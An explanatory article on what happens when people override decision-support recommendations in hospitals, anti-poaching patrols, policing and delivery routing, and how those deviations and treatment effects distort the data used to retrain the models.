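# When human operators deviate from AI recommendations and the system learns from it

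## The loop between advice, action and training data

Decision-support software recommends an action to a person who is free to do something else. A hospital's ordering system warns a doctor against prescribing a drug, a routing program suggests an order of stops to a driver, and a conservation program suggests which part of a park rangers should search. Organisations usually leave people this freedom on purpose, because people have information the software lacks, such as what a doctor sees when examining a patient. As a result, people often do something other than what the software recommends.

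Engineers retrain the software on records of earlier cases, in which people followed some of its advice and ignored the rest. Those choices therefore shape the next version, whether or not anyone planned for it.

### Once round the loop

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 67-year-old with heart failure. An AI system recommends that the patient's primary care clinician start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts the risk of a hospital stay for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, and the patient may or may not be hospitalized while waiting for the appointment. Some of this information reaches a database. Engineers later use the database to train a new version of the system, which then advises the same clinicians.

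A complete record of one pass through this loop has four parts, (x, r, a, y): the case, the recommendation, the action and the outcome. Here x is what the system knew about the patient, r is "start the drug", a is the referral, and y is whether the patient went into hospital within, say, 90 days.

Some designs record additional data. Singh and colleagues store the clinician's identity, the payment contract that applied, and whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected the advice. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, allow r to be blank when the algorithm offers no advice. Records with a blank r are useful because they show what people do without advice.

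### Four settings

Rangers in Uganda and Cambodia have field-tested the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), a program that learns from past patrols to predict where poachers are likely to strike. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) divides each park into one-kilometre squares. The square and its terrain are the case, the recommendation is where to go, the action is where the rangers went, and the outcome is whether they found a snare or other sign of poaching. Small teams patrol large areas, with 72 rangers covering the 4,300 square kilometres of Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary.

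A police shift follows much the same pattern. Software ranks city blocks by forecast crime, and officers get a list of blocks to drive through between emergency calls. They reach some of the blocks. The outcome includes both crimes that residents report from anywhere and offences that officers come across wherever they are.

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's ordering system checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if it finds a possible problem. The doctor then cancels the order, changes it, or dismisses the warning, often by picking a reason from a menu. The outcome that matters is whether the drug harms the patient.

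Delivery software proposes an order for the stops on a route, typically the quickest it can compute, and the driver chooses at each stop where to go next. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes training data in which Amazon routes average 148 stops, so a driver makes many of these choices in a day. The outcome is the time taken, the distance driven and the number of parcels that reach a customer.

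### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction describes the world, such as that a patient is at high risk or that a square probably holds snares, while a recommendation names an action, such as giving a drug or searching the square. Microsoft's *Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS)* describes a system that produces both a heat map of likely attacks, which is a prediction, and a set of patrol routes, which is a recommendation. Rangers may take the routes or plan their own from the map.

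Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that the risk maps were about to ship with SMART, the software parks already use for patrol records, while the route feature still needed work. The developers had learned that rangers follow clues such as trampled grass and rarely stay on a single path, so an exact route was unrealistic.

Complying with a recommendation means doing what it names, but it's less clear what complying with a prediction means. A nurse who reads "high risk", looks in on the patient and decides to change nothing has not disobeyed anything. Compliance has a definite meaning here only if someone has specified the response the prediction calls for, such as a visit within the hour. Otherwise, one can measure only whether behaviour differs when the prediction is on the screen. Many alerts fall between recommendations and predictions. For example, "This patient is allergic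 to penicillin" states a fact, but everybody on the ward reads it as "don't give penicillin".

### Deviation, override and the compliance rate

The operator is the person who receives a recommendation and decides what to do. A deviation is any difference between the recommended action and the action taken, whatever its cause. An override is a deviation that the operator chose. For example, a ranger who goes elsewhere because the recommended valley seems not worth visiting has overridden the recommendation, while one who turns back at a flooded river has only deviated from it. Hospital studies use the term more loosely and generally count every dismissed alert as an override. The compliance rate is the share of recommendations that operators carry out.

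Clinicians often override medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Clinicians override some alerts less often. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, they overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (about 37%) about painkillers for patients with certain gene variants. The override rate for these alerts was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology.

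None of these figures is an error rate, because overrides can be appropriate. Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

The compliance rate also depends on whether one counts routes or segments. Li and Phillips, in a capstone project at MIT, compared planned and actual stop orders on 55,525 routes of a soft drink company in Mexico and the United States. Crews departed from the plan on 75.1% of routes, so the compliance rate by route is about 25%. But on the routes with a deviation, only about 55% of the segments were off plan. Averaged over all routes, crews drove roughly 58% of segments as planned.

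### Baseline practice and the effective policy

What operators do when they don't follow the advice matters as much as how often they follow it. In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026), the expected loss of a recommendation depends on both. Baseline practice is what operators would do without a recommendation, and the effective policy is the mixture of recommended and baseline actions they actually carry out.

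Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, write the mixture as a formula:

effective policy = θ × (recommended policy) + (1 − θ) × (baseline policy)

They call θ the adherence level. It runs from 0, where the operator ignores the algorithm, to 1, where the operator always follows it.

Suppose a program recommends the eastern sector of a park every morning, and rangers left to themselves would go east on 20% of mornings. If θ is 0.5, they go east on 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60% of mornings. If they would have gone east on 80% of mornings by themselves, they go east on 90% with the same θ.

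The example also shows how a log can overstate compliance. Rangers went where the program recommended on 60 of 100 mornings, but on 20 of those they would have gone there anyway, so the advice changed where they went on only 40. Agreement and obedience look identical in the log, so θ equals the logged compliance rate only if baseline practice never picks the recommended action or operators follow every recommendation.

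*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) names four kinds of decision. A decision is "always aligned" if it matches the recommendation whether or not the operator sees it, "never aligned" if it matches in neither case, "yielding" if it matches only when the operator sees the recommendation, and "contrarian" if it matches only when the operator doesn't. The rangers' 100 mornings contain 20 always aligned, 40 never aligned and 40 yielding decisions. The mixture formula excludes contrarian decisions because it assumes that advice can only move people towards the recommended action. A single record can't show which kind of decision it holds, because it shows what the operator did either with the advice or without it, but not both.

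### What each missing part costs

Few logs hold all four parts of the record, and the gaps do different kinds of damage.

Suppose a log records a program's recommendations but not whether clinicians follow them. The program recommends a drug for 100 patients, and clinicians give it to 40. If 70% of patients stay out of hospital with the drug and 50% without it, and the two groups are otherwise alike, then 28 of the 40 treated patients and 30 of the 60 untreated patients stay out. The log shows 100 recommendations and 58 good outcomes, compared with the 50 expected if nobody took the drug. The drug therefore seems to add 8 percentage points, when it actually adds 20. The 8 points are a fair estimate of the effect of recommending the drug at 40% compliance, but a model that treats them as the effect of the drug itself will undervalue it, and the error grows as fewer clinicians prescribe it.

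Logs often record actions imprecisely. Xu and colleagues had to reconstruct patrols from GPS points that rangers typically record once every 30 minutes, so they know roughly how far a patrol went through a square but not how long it spent there or whether it stopped for lunch. Hospital logs can also misclassify what a doctor did. Poly and colleagues list "will adjust dose as recommended" among the common reasons doctors give for overriding a dose alert. If the log records the override but not the dose that followed, it counts a doctor who took the advice as having ignored it.

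The Amazon data, by contrast, record the action but not the recommendation. They include the order in which drivers visited their stops and a rating of its quality, but no planned order. This was good enough for the organisers, who wanted programs that imitate experienced drivers. But the data can't show when drivers departed from a plan, or whether a good route was the driver's idea or the software's.

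*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) analyzes 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they computed the quickest routes themselves and treated those as the recommendations. They estimate that the couriers' deviations increased predicted travel time by 91% on average, with a median of 54%. These results are better evidence of how couriers choose their stops than of whether they disregard recommendations, since the couriers may never have seen the computed routes.

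A log with both orders still needs checking, because perfect compliance can mean that someone copied the plan into the field for the action. Li and Phillips found distribution centres and months with no deviations and excluded those records as probable entry errors. This seems reasonable, though if some of those crews did follow the plan, the 75.1% is a little too high.

A log without outcomes records what operators preferred but not whether they were right. Outcomes are usually missing from research on medication alerts. Only 5 of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked at harm from the drugs. The other studies can report that a panel found an override appropriate, but that is an opinion about the decision based on the patient's chart.

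Without the details of the case, a justified exception looks like a judgment that the advice was wrong. Singh and colleagues give the example of an experienced internist who rejects the heart drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6. If the potassium reading is removed, the remaining data show only that an expert turned down the drug. The same thing happens when the deciding fact never enters the system, as when a patient tells the doctor about skipped pills and nobody writes it in the chart.

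### What goes wrong even in a full record

A log with all four parts can still teach the next model something false, in three ways.

Human action can change the outcomes that a model learns from. When rangers patrol a square that the model rates as dangerous, their presence keeps poachers away, and the log records little poaching there. A model that learns from the log without accounting for the patrol will underestimate how dangerous the square would be without patrols. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that patrols reduce poaching activity in one square and shift the risk to neighbouring squares. When rangers follow only some of the program's recommendations, these effects occur in and around the squares they visited, which may not be the ones it recommended.

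Other outcomes go unseen. Rangers have never patrolled many parts of the parks that Xu and colleagues studied. Where they have patrolled, they can miss snares, because poachers hide them well and rangers walk only a few paths through each square. The more ground they cover, the larger the share of squares in which they find something. Records of finds are reliable, but "nothing found" may mean either that there was no snare or that the rangers missed it. These uncertain negatives make up as much as 99.6% of the records.

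The system can credit outcomes to the wrong cause. Singh and colleagues point out that a patient who improves after starting the recommended drug could have improved because another medicine was changed at the same time, and that a patient hospitalized after an override might have been hospitalized anyway. Partial compliance makes this worse because operators don't choose at random which advice to follow. If clinicians tend to override the recommendation for their sickest patients, the patients who got the drug will do better than the others even if the drug does nothing.

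## Why operators depart from a recommendation

Suppose a hospital database records that a system recommended a heart drug and the clinician didn't prescribe it. The clinician may have known something the system didn't, disagreed with the recommendation, run out of time, followed a clinic rule, or never prescribed the drug before. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into these five categories, which they call context, judgment, workflow, protocol and capability. The table lists them alongside causes from other studies.

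| Cause | Example | Nearest of the five categories | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the system lacks | The patient admits to skipping pills | Context | Add the missing fact to the record |
| Disagreement on the same facts | An internist thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | Judgment | Reconsider the recommendation |
| A different goal | A police officer leaves an assigned area to help a colleague | None | Decide which goal should count |
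| Advice that nobody can carry out | A patrol route crosses a lake | Workflow, loosely | Stop recommending it |
| Lack of time | The visit ends before the doctor can explain the drug | Workflow | Leave the case out of the training data |
| Institutional rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Protocol | Build the rule into the system |
| Lack of skill | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Capability | Help the nurse practitioner |
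| Distrust | An officer believes no computer can predict crime | None | Show evidence that the system works, if there is any |

Whether an override is one of context or judgment depends on the information the system had as much as on the clinician. The internist's refusal is a judgment override if the system had the potassium reading, and a context override if it didn't.

### What the five categories miss

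Singh and colleagues developed their categories while working on one system for chronic disease care and have not yet published a test of them. The categories fit that setting better than they fit forestry or police patrols.

Singh and colleagues have no category for overrides that arise from a different goal. They record how a clinic is paid, because a clinic paid per visit gains from a referral, while one paid more for healthy patients doesn't. But they count a clinician's learned habits that suit per-visit payment as low "alignment capability". Treating a difference in goals as the clinician's shortcoming may be fair when the system's goal is right, but it prevents overrides from revealing when that goal is wrong.

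There is also no category for distrust. A clinician who dismisses advice without reading it would probably be placed in the judgment category, which counts fully when the system learns what to recommend. The system would then treat the dismissal as an expert opinion, unless it had already learned to discount that clinician.

Singh and colleagues leave workflow overrides out of the training data, which makes sense if the clinician agreed with the advice but was too busy to act on it. But if the advice was impossible to follow, leaving out the record means the system will keep giving it.

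### Patrol routes that ignored the terrain

*PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-day trial in Uganda in spring 2014, one of the first field tests of the anti-poaching program of the same name. One of the program's routes ran straight across a body of water, so the patrollers walked around it.

The next trial was a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest in November 2014. The program had divided the forest into one-kilometre squares and joined them with straight lines, without any data on elevation. At one point the route led north into a square that was extremely difficult to reach because of the change in elevation. The patrollers went northwest instead, where the slope was gentler. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues admit in *Deploying PAWS* that they hadn't anticipated how serious a problem leaving out the terrain would be.

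The developers could see the rangers' real reason because they had the GPS track, the suggested route and the terrain, and some of them also went on patrol with the team. A list of the squares visited would show only that the rangers skipped the northern square and chose the northwestern one, as they might have done if they expected to find more snares there.

They rebuilt the program around a virtual street map. They divided each square into pieces 50 metres across and joined the pieces that are easy to walk on, such as ridgelines, streams and old patrol tracks. Tigers and poachers use ridgelines and streams too, so the easier routes were also better places to look.

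The new program measures effort as the equivalent distance on flat ground. On gentle slopes it adds eight kilometres for every kilometre of ascent, so a two-kilometre walk that climbs 250 metres counts as four kilometres. It rules out slopes steeper than 30 degrees and limits a day's patrol to the equivalent of 10 flat kilometres.

Some of the redesigned routes were still flawed because they led up a mountain, a short way down the far side and back up again. The program only let patrols turn round at certain points. Patrollers find this annoying and skip the descent, so Fang and colleagues made mountaintops turning points as well. Unlike the lake, the descent was passable, but the patrollers didn't think it was worth the effort, so this deviation is closer to a judgment about the route.

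The team mostly followed the suggested route on a patrol in August 2015, but that was only one day, and Fang and colleagues don't give a compliance rate from before or after the redesign. Patrol planners also told them that the program's top routes were close to those the planners would draw themselves, so some of the improvement may be agreement that would have happened without the program.

### Predicted crime squares in Philadelphia

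Police in Philadelphia tested crime predictions between June 2015 and January 2016. For every eight-hour shift, software called HunchLab picked three squares in each district, each 500 feet on a side. In some districts, the police assigned a car to patrol these squares. In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher analyze 101 sets of field notes by researchers who rode along.

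Some officers thought the software lacked information they had. Two reported that their square hadn't moved after a homicide a block outside it. Ratcliffe and colleagues think the officers were expecting a retaliatory shooting nearby, and such shootings do occur. One officer told the researchers to ask street officers where the squares should be.

The two officers also complained that the software flagged roughly the same squares night after night, although no violent crime happened in them. This is weaker evidence against the software than they thought, because a violent crime in any one 500-foot square on a given night is very unlikely, even in a dangerous district, and a patrol car may help prevent one.

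Other officers rejected the whole idea. "No computer algorithm can interpret real life," one said. Ratcliffe and colleagues suspect that even catching a predicted crime in progress once or twice would not change many of these officers' minds.

Many objections were about goals. The assigned cars didn't have to answer calls from outside their squares, and one pair of officers got angrier with every call they had to leave to others. They felt they owed it to their colleagues to share the work and to come quickly when someone was in danger. The rules allowed them to back up a colleague who asked for help, but officers didn't clearly understand this early in the experiment, so some may have stayed in their squares only because they misunderstood the rule.

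Officers generally accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which use the same crime data, so Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that they may have minded being told where to go more than they doubted the data. Some officers liked the squares. One had worked in her district for years and was surprised to find streets she had never patrolled.

The field notes are good evidence of what officers thought, but they can't establish why a particular car left its square on a particular night. The reasons officers gave may also not have been their real ones. Ratcliffe and colleagues couldn't tell whether those who complained about accuracy wanted better predictions or were just looking for faults in software they disliked.

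### Officers on a schedule, tracked by GPS

One response to low compliance is to track where people go. In an experiment in the south of Birmingham, England, from November 2012 to November 2013, police officers had to visit crime hot spots on foot for 15 minutes at a time, at least three times per shift. Their radios recorded their positions. In *The Collateral Consequences of GPS-Led Supervision in Hot Spots Policing*, Wain, Ariel and Tankebe compared survey replies from 38 of these officers with those from 42 officers in Coventry, who patrolled high-crime areas on foot without the tracking or the strict schedule.

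The Birmingham officers found 15-minute patrols less useful than the Coventry officers did. They were also more likely to say that their supervisors assigned duties unfairly and rarely explained decisions. The two groups didn't differ in how much they enjoyed their jobs or trusted their colleagues.

Although they didn't have the schedule, the Coventry officers were more likely than the Birmingham officers to say that hot-spot policing limited their freedom to choose where to patrol. This comparison doesn't support Wain and colleagues' conclusion that the Birmingham officers felt strongly that they had lost discretion.

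The survey can't separate the effect of tracking from the effect of the schedule. It also took place only after the patrols had started, and the two areas may have differed before then. Poor supervision may explain part of the dislike, since an officer with no particular task could easily find a 15-minute visit pointless. Sergeants were supposed to give officers up-to-date sheets with tasks and the names of active offenders, but a month after the sheets were introduced, only one sergeant was still updating them.

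Wain and colleagues didn't compare the officers' attitudes with their GPS records, so it is unclear whether those who disliked the patrols skipped more of them. If they went anyway because their radios would have revealed a skipped patrol, their visits are very weak evidence of whether the hot spots were well chosen.

### Four ways to handle advice about sepsis

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can cause low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four sepsis patients from real hospital records. The clinicians received advice from an AI model for three of the four patients. The researchers chose cases in which the model's advice differed from common practice.

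With the advice, clinicians chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time. Without it, they did so 33% of the time. Their comments revealed more than these totals:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice and made all 21 of their decisions by themselves.
- Twelve negotiated with it. They might accept the drug but change the dose, add fluids, or wait to see how the patient responded.
- Three considered it, and either accepted it completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were of their own view.
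- Two trusted it and followed at least part of it every time. Singh and colleagues call this "rely".

A log with one field for "accepted" or "rejected" suits only the three clinicians who considered the advice. One clinician who negotiated had no real objection to a recommended vasopressor, but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. The log would record a rejection, although the disagreement was mostly about timing.

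The clinicians' reasons also spanned several categories. Eight expected the model to follow treatment guidelines, which put fluids first. Several distrusted it because its doses looked strange. One compared a recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". That clinician's distrust came from a design choice that made the dose small. The developers had sorted past doses into five levels, and most four-hour periods in the data involved little fluid.

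Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to test whether fluids would help. Such information could justify an override on a real ward. But the clinicians in the study couldn't examine a patient and had roughly the same information as the model, so private information can't explain why they rejected its advice.

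Research on judges suggests that some people who override an algorithm use extra information well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions and then added details from case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances. The added details improved the model's predictions for the judges who beat the algorithm but worsened them for the others. The better judges may have been picking out relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, though 62 judges is a small sample.

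### Acceptance without judgment

People can also follow advice for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. Singh and colleagues describe an early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. The system can learn almost nothing from her decisions, even though she looks like an ideal user.

Suppose that 80% of a system's recommendations are right. If a clinician accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often, the ones she accepts still have an 80% chance of being right. If a careful colleague accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, those he accepts have about a 93% chance of being right, and those he rejects have about a 22% chance.

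The two clinicians' acceptance rates won't always distinguish them. If 98% of the recommendations are right, the careful clinician accepts about 94% overall, close to his colleague's 95%. Distinguishing them would require checking whether each accepts good advice more often than bad. Singh and colleagues suggest using patient outcomes for this, but outcomes can take months to arrive. Until then, their system would give both clinicians' acceptances the same weight and favour whatever it already recommends.

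Operators sometimes accept a recommendation by mistake. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert came with a drug order already ticked, and in four cases the doctor appears to have signed the order by accident. One patient noticed the error when their visit summary listed a drug they had never taken.

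### When an emergency calls a patrol away

An officer who leaves the assigned square to answer an emergency hasn't overridden the advice, but if the log records only the car's position, this looks the same as leaving because the square seemed pointless.

Adding the record of emergency calls would help, but it wouldn't explain every departure. An officer who dislikes the recommended square can volunteer for a call that another car could have taken. In Philadelphia, one officer with ten jobs waiting made it sarcastically clear that he wasn't going to patrol the square. He was short of time, but he may also have doubted that the square was worth patrolling.

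Deleting these shifts from the training data creates another problem, because emergencies are more common on busy nights. If operators take the car away on 40 nights out of 100, a model trained only on the other 60 will mostly learn what happens on quiet nights.

### How much recorded reasons reveal

Samal and colleagues studied an alert that doctors had to accept, defer or give a reason for overriding before they could continue. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. The most common reasons were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement (283), review the chart (188) or discuss the matter with the patient (179).

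These answers describe what the doctor planned to do next, but not what, if anything, was wrong with the advice. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, so many doctors may not have been ready to decide. One wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early."

The 98 typed comments were more varied. "Angioedema to ACE!" means the patient had once had dangerous swelling after taking the recommended type of drug, which is a very good reason to refuse it. "Not PCP" means the alert had reached someone other than the patient's primary care physician. "Done" suggests the doctor had already taken the advice, and "x" gives no reason.

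Doctors may also act on an alert after dismissing it. In the trial, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts got orders in line with the recommendations, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors didn't see them. Yet doctors signed only about a third of the orders they had placed through the alert itself. Samal and colleagues infer that the alerts may have influenced what doctors ordered elsewhere in the system, in which case some recorded overrides were delayed compliance.

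Sometimes the alert itself is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asks physicians to verify a patient's home medications but appears too soon if they open the list before the pharmacists have done their part. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new. Neither problem fits the five categories well, since a doctor can dismiss such an alert without objecting to the treatment.

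Larger datasets have even less detail. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians chose no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, so about four in five overrides have no recorded cause. Clinicians typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

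A record may not even show that an override happened. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* checked 65 overridden alerts by hand and found that the extracted data matched the patient's chart in 88% of cases. The rest didn't match because some alerts were missing from the chart.

Software can help people read comments, but it can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down. *Why do users override alerts?* used a language model to summarise comments from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, but the researchers first had to remove empty comments, single characters and entries such as "na" and "ok".

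Because Singh and colleagues don't expect clinicians to label their own overrides reliably, they propose estimating the probability of each category from the stated reason, what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides and what other clinicians do. For example, they consider lack of skill a more likely cause if 85% of highly capable clinicians accept a recommendation that one clinician rejects. That is a reasonable guess if the clinician rejects the same advice for patient after patient. It is much weaker for a single rejection, because the other clinicians were treating different patients, and this one may have learned something in the room that wasn't recorded in the chart.

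## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome the next model learns from

Patrols can make a dangerous square look safe in the records, and treatment can make dangerously ill patients look low-risk. A hospital's model flags patients who are likely to die, doctors treat them, and some survive.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this a label inversion, meaning a change in a recorded outcome due to the influence of a deployed model. The label is the outcome that engineers train the model to predict, such as "died" or "survived". An inverted label correctly records that the patient survived, and is misleading only as evidence of what happens when nobody responds to the warning signs.

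The problem affects predictions about the future, but treatment can't change a diagnosis that was already true when the hospital collected the data. *Actions Have Consequences*, a 2026 paper on detecting the problem, uses the broader term "outcome performativity" for any task where the outcome depends on both the case and the prediction.

### An alert for patients who die 40% of the time

Suppose that patients with a certain pattern of test results die 40% of the time if nobody treats them early. A model raises an alert whenever the predicted risk is above 35%, so it flags all of them. Acting on the alert halves the risk, and clinicians act on a share c of alerts. The hospital then records a risk of

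0.4 × (1 − 0.5c)

If clinicians act on 60% of the alerts, 280 out of 1,000 such patients die instead of 400, so the recorded risk is 28%. A model retrained on these records predicts a 28% risk, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't flag these patients. If clinicians treat early only when they see an alert, 400 of the next 1,000 patients die.

The same thing happens at any compliance rate above 25%, because the recorded risk is then below 35%. If clinicians ignore most alerts and act on only 20%, the hospital records a risk of 36% and the retrained model still issues the alert, but the alert saves just 40 lives per 1,000 patients.

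These deaths bring the recorded risk back to 40%, so the next retrained model flags the patients again. At 60% compliance, deaths alternate between 280 and 400. If nothing else had changed, a hospital that never retrained its model would have stayed at 280.

### Identical patients in two wards

Suppose that clinicians in one ward act on 80% of alerts and clinicians in another act on 20%. The two wards have identical patients, but the hospital records a risk of 24% in the first and 36% in the second. If the ward is one of the model's inputs, the retrained model will treat being in the second ward as a risk factor.

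The new model raises alerts only in the second ward, where clinicians ignore four out of five. In the first ward, where clinicians would have acted on them, the alerts stop and the death rate rises from 24% to 40%.

Removing the ward from the inputs doesn't solve this. If the wards are the same size, the combined recorded risk is 30%, and neither ward gets alerts. Other inputs, such as a blood test that only one ward orders, can still reveal the ward.

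Low compliance has the same effect on the calculation whatever its cause. A ward will appear to have sicker patients whether its nurses had no time to respond or its doctors distrust the software.

### What a retrained model estimates

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give a formal account of the problem. Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient, and let Y be 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. The original score, ρ₀, estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for patients with those characteristics. Engineers fit the next score, ρ₁, to data from a period when doctors could see ρ₀, so it estimates

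E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

The "do" term means that someone computed the old score and gave it to people who could act on it. The new score can accurately estimate the risk to patients whose doctors see the old score, but the hospital removes the old score when it installs the new one. In the earlier example, 28% is the right risk only while the alert stays on.

Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that makes emergency admission more likely. Doctors learn this from the first score and take patients off the drug. If engineers then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, it will underestimate how dangerous the drug is.

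They also analyse many successive updates, where each score depends on the one before it: ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁). A higher score prompts more treatment, which lowers the risk, so h slopes downwards. h leaves exactly one score unchanged, and successive scores land on alternate sides of it.

For example, suppose doctors respond in proportion to the score, so that the risk is 0.4 × (1 − score). The scores go 40%, 24%, 30.4%, 27.8% and eventually settle at about 28.6%. If doctors respond more strongly and the risk is 0.4 × (1 − 2.5 × score), the scores keep alternating between 40% and 0%. Liley and colleagues prove that the scores keep alternating if the slope of h at the unchanged value is −1 or steeper, unless they start at exactly that value. Their proof assumes that treatment changes smoothly with the score. An alert threshold changes treatment abruptly, but it can produce the same alternation.

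Scores that settle are accurate in the sense that each predicts the risk that remains after doctors have responded to it. But Liley and colleagues show by counterexample that using these scores to decide whom to treat doesn't always give the fewest bad outcomes for a fixed treatment budget. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse after an update, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

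In Liley and colleagues' account, compliance affects how strongly treatment responds to the score but has no symbol of its own. They assume that this response stays the same from one update to the next. If a ward becomes busier and its staff act on fewer alerts, the recorded risk changes even if the patients and the model stay the same.

Updating a risk score that doctors already use is a practical problem in Scotland. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new national score that follows earlier ones and was built from the records of about 4.8 million residents. It also discusses the open challenge of updating such scores safely.

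### A simulation with 130,000 patients

Vaid and colleagues simulated the loop using real intensive-care records from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. To simulate responses to the model, they sometimes changed a patient's outcome from death to survival when the model had correctly flagged that patient.

Vaid and colleagues used two rates. The intervention rate is the share of correct alerts that lead to a change in care, whether or not it helps. The effective intervention rate is the share that lead to a change that prevents the outcome. In the 40% example, treatment saves half of the patients who would otherwise die, so 60% compliance gives an effective intervention rate of 30%. The team tried rates from 5% to 75% and compared them with a rate of zero.

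In the first scenario, they divided the Boston data into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, used it in the next, and then retrained it. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, one retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who dies higher than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Specificity, the share of survivors the model leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Out of 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730.

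Vaid and colleagues reset the threshold after every retraining so that the model still flagged 90% of the patients who died. The damage therefore appears as false alarms rather than vanishing alerts. A hospital that kept a fixed threshold would miss patients instead.

The drop from 0.44 to 0.27 is also less typical than it looks. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at the lowest rate, 5%, and to 0.41 at 50%. The tenfold increase in the rate added only 0.07 to the 0.12 lost at 5%.

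One possible reason is that the simulation also included neglect. Vaid and colleagues assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe would have a bad outcome because staff paid them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. If the model flags 90 of them and has a specificity of 0.44, a 5% effective intervention rate prevents about 4.5 deaths, while neglect causes about four. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining harms a model even with "no or minimal" neglect, but these figures include neglect, so they don't isolate the effect of successful treatment.

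The second scenario involved two models used one after the other. The first predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal. Engineers later trained the second to predict death, using data from patients whose care the first had informed. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. Preventing 18 of these deaths, at the 5% rate, reduced the second model's specificity from 0.63 to 0.58, and preventing 185, at the 50% rate, reduced it to 0.54. The hospital might never have retrained the first model, and the people building the second might not know that the first existed.

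In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once. Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, so Vaid and colleagues counted the other model's prediction as invalid. At an intervention rate of 10%, this rule invalidated fewer than 1% of 23,053 predictions from each model. At 75%, it invalidated 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the death predictions. These numbers depend heavily on the rule, because a prediction it counts as invalid can still be right.

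The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the model in the published version lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The preprint's drop from 0.44 to 0.27 is a loss of 38.6%, which matches the largest loss in that range. In the second scenario, the published losses of 8% to 15% of specificity are almost the same as the preprint's.

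### Why simple repairs fall short

Vaid and colleagues tried removing from the training data patients whose treatment changed because of an alert, or adding an input that marked them. In the first scenario, these fixes mostly failed to restore specificity. In the second, they helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones.

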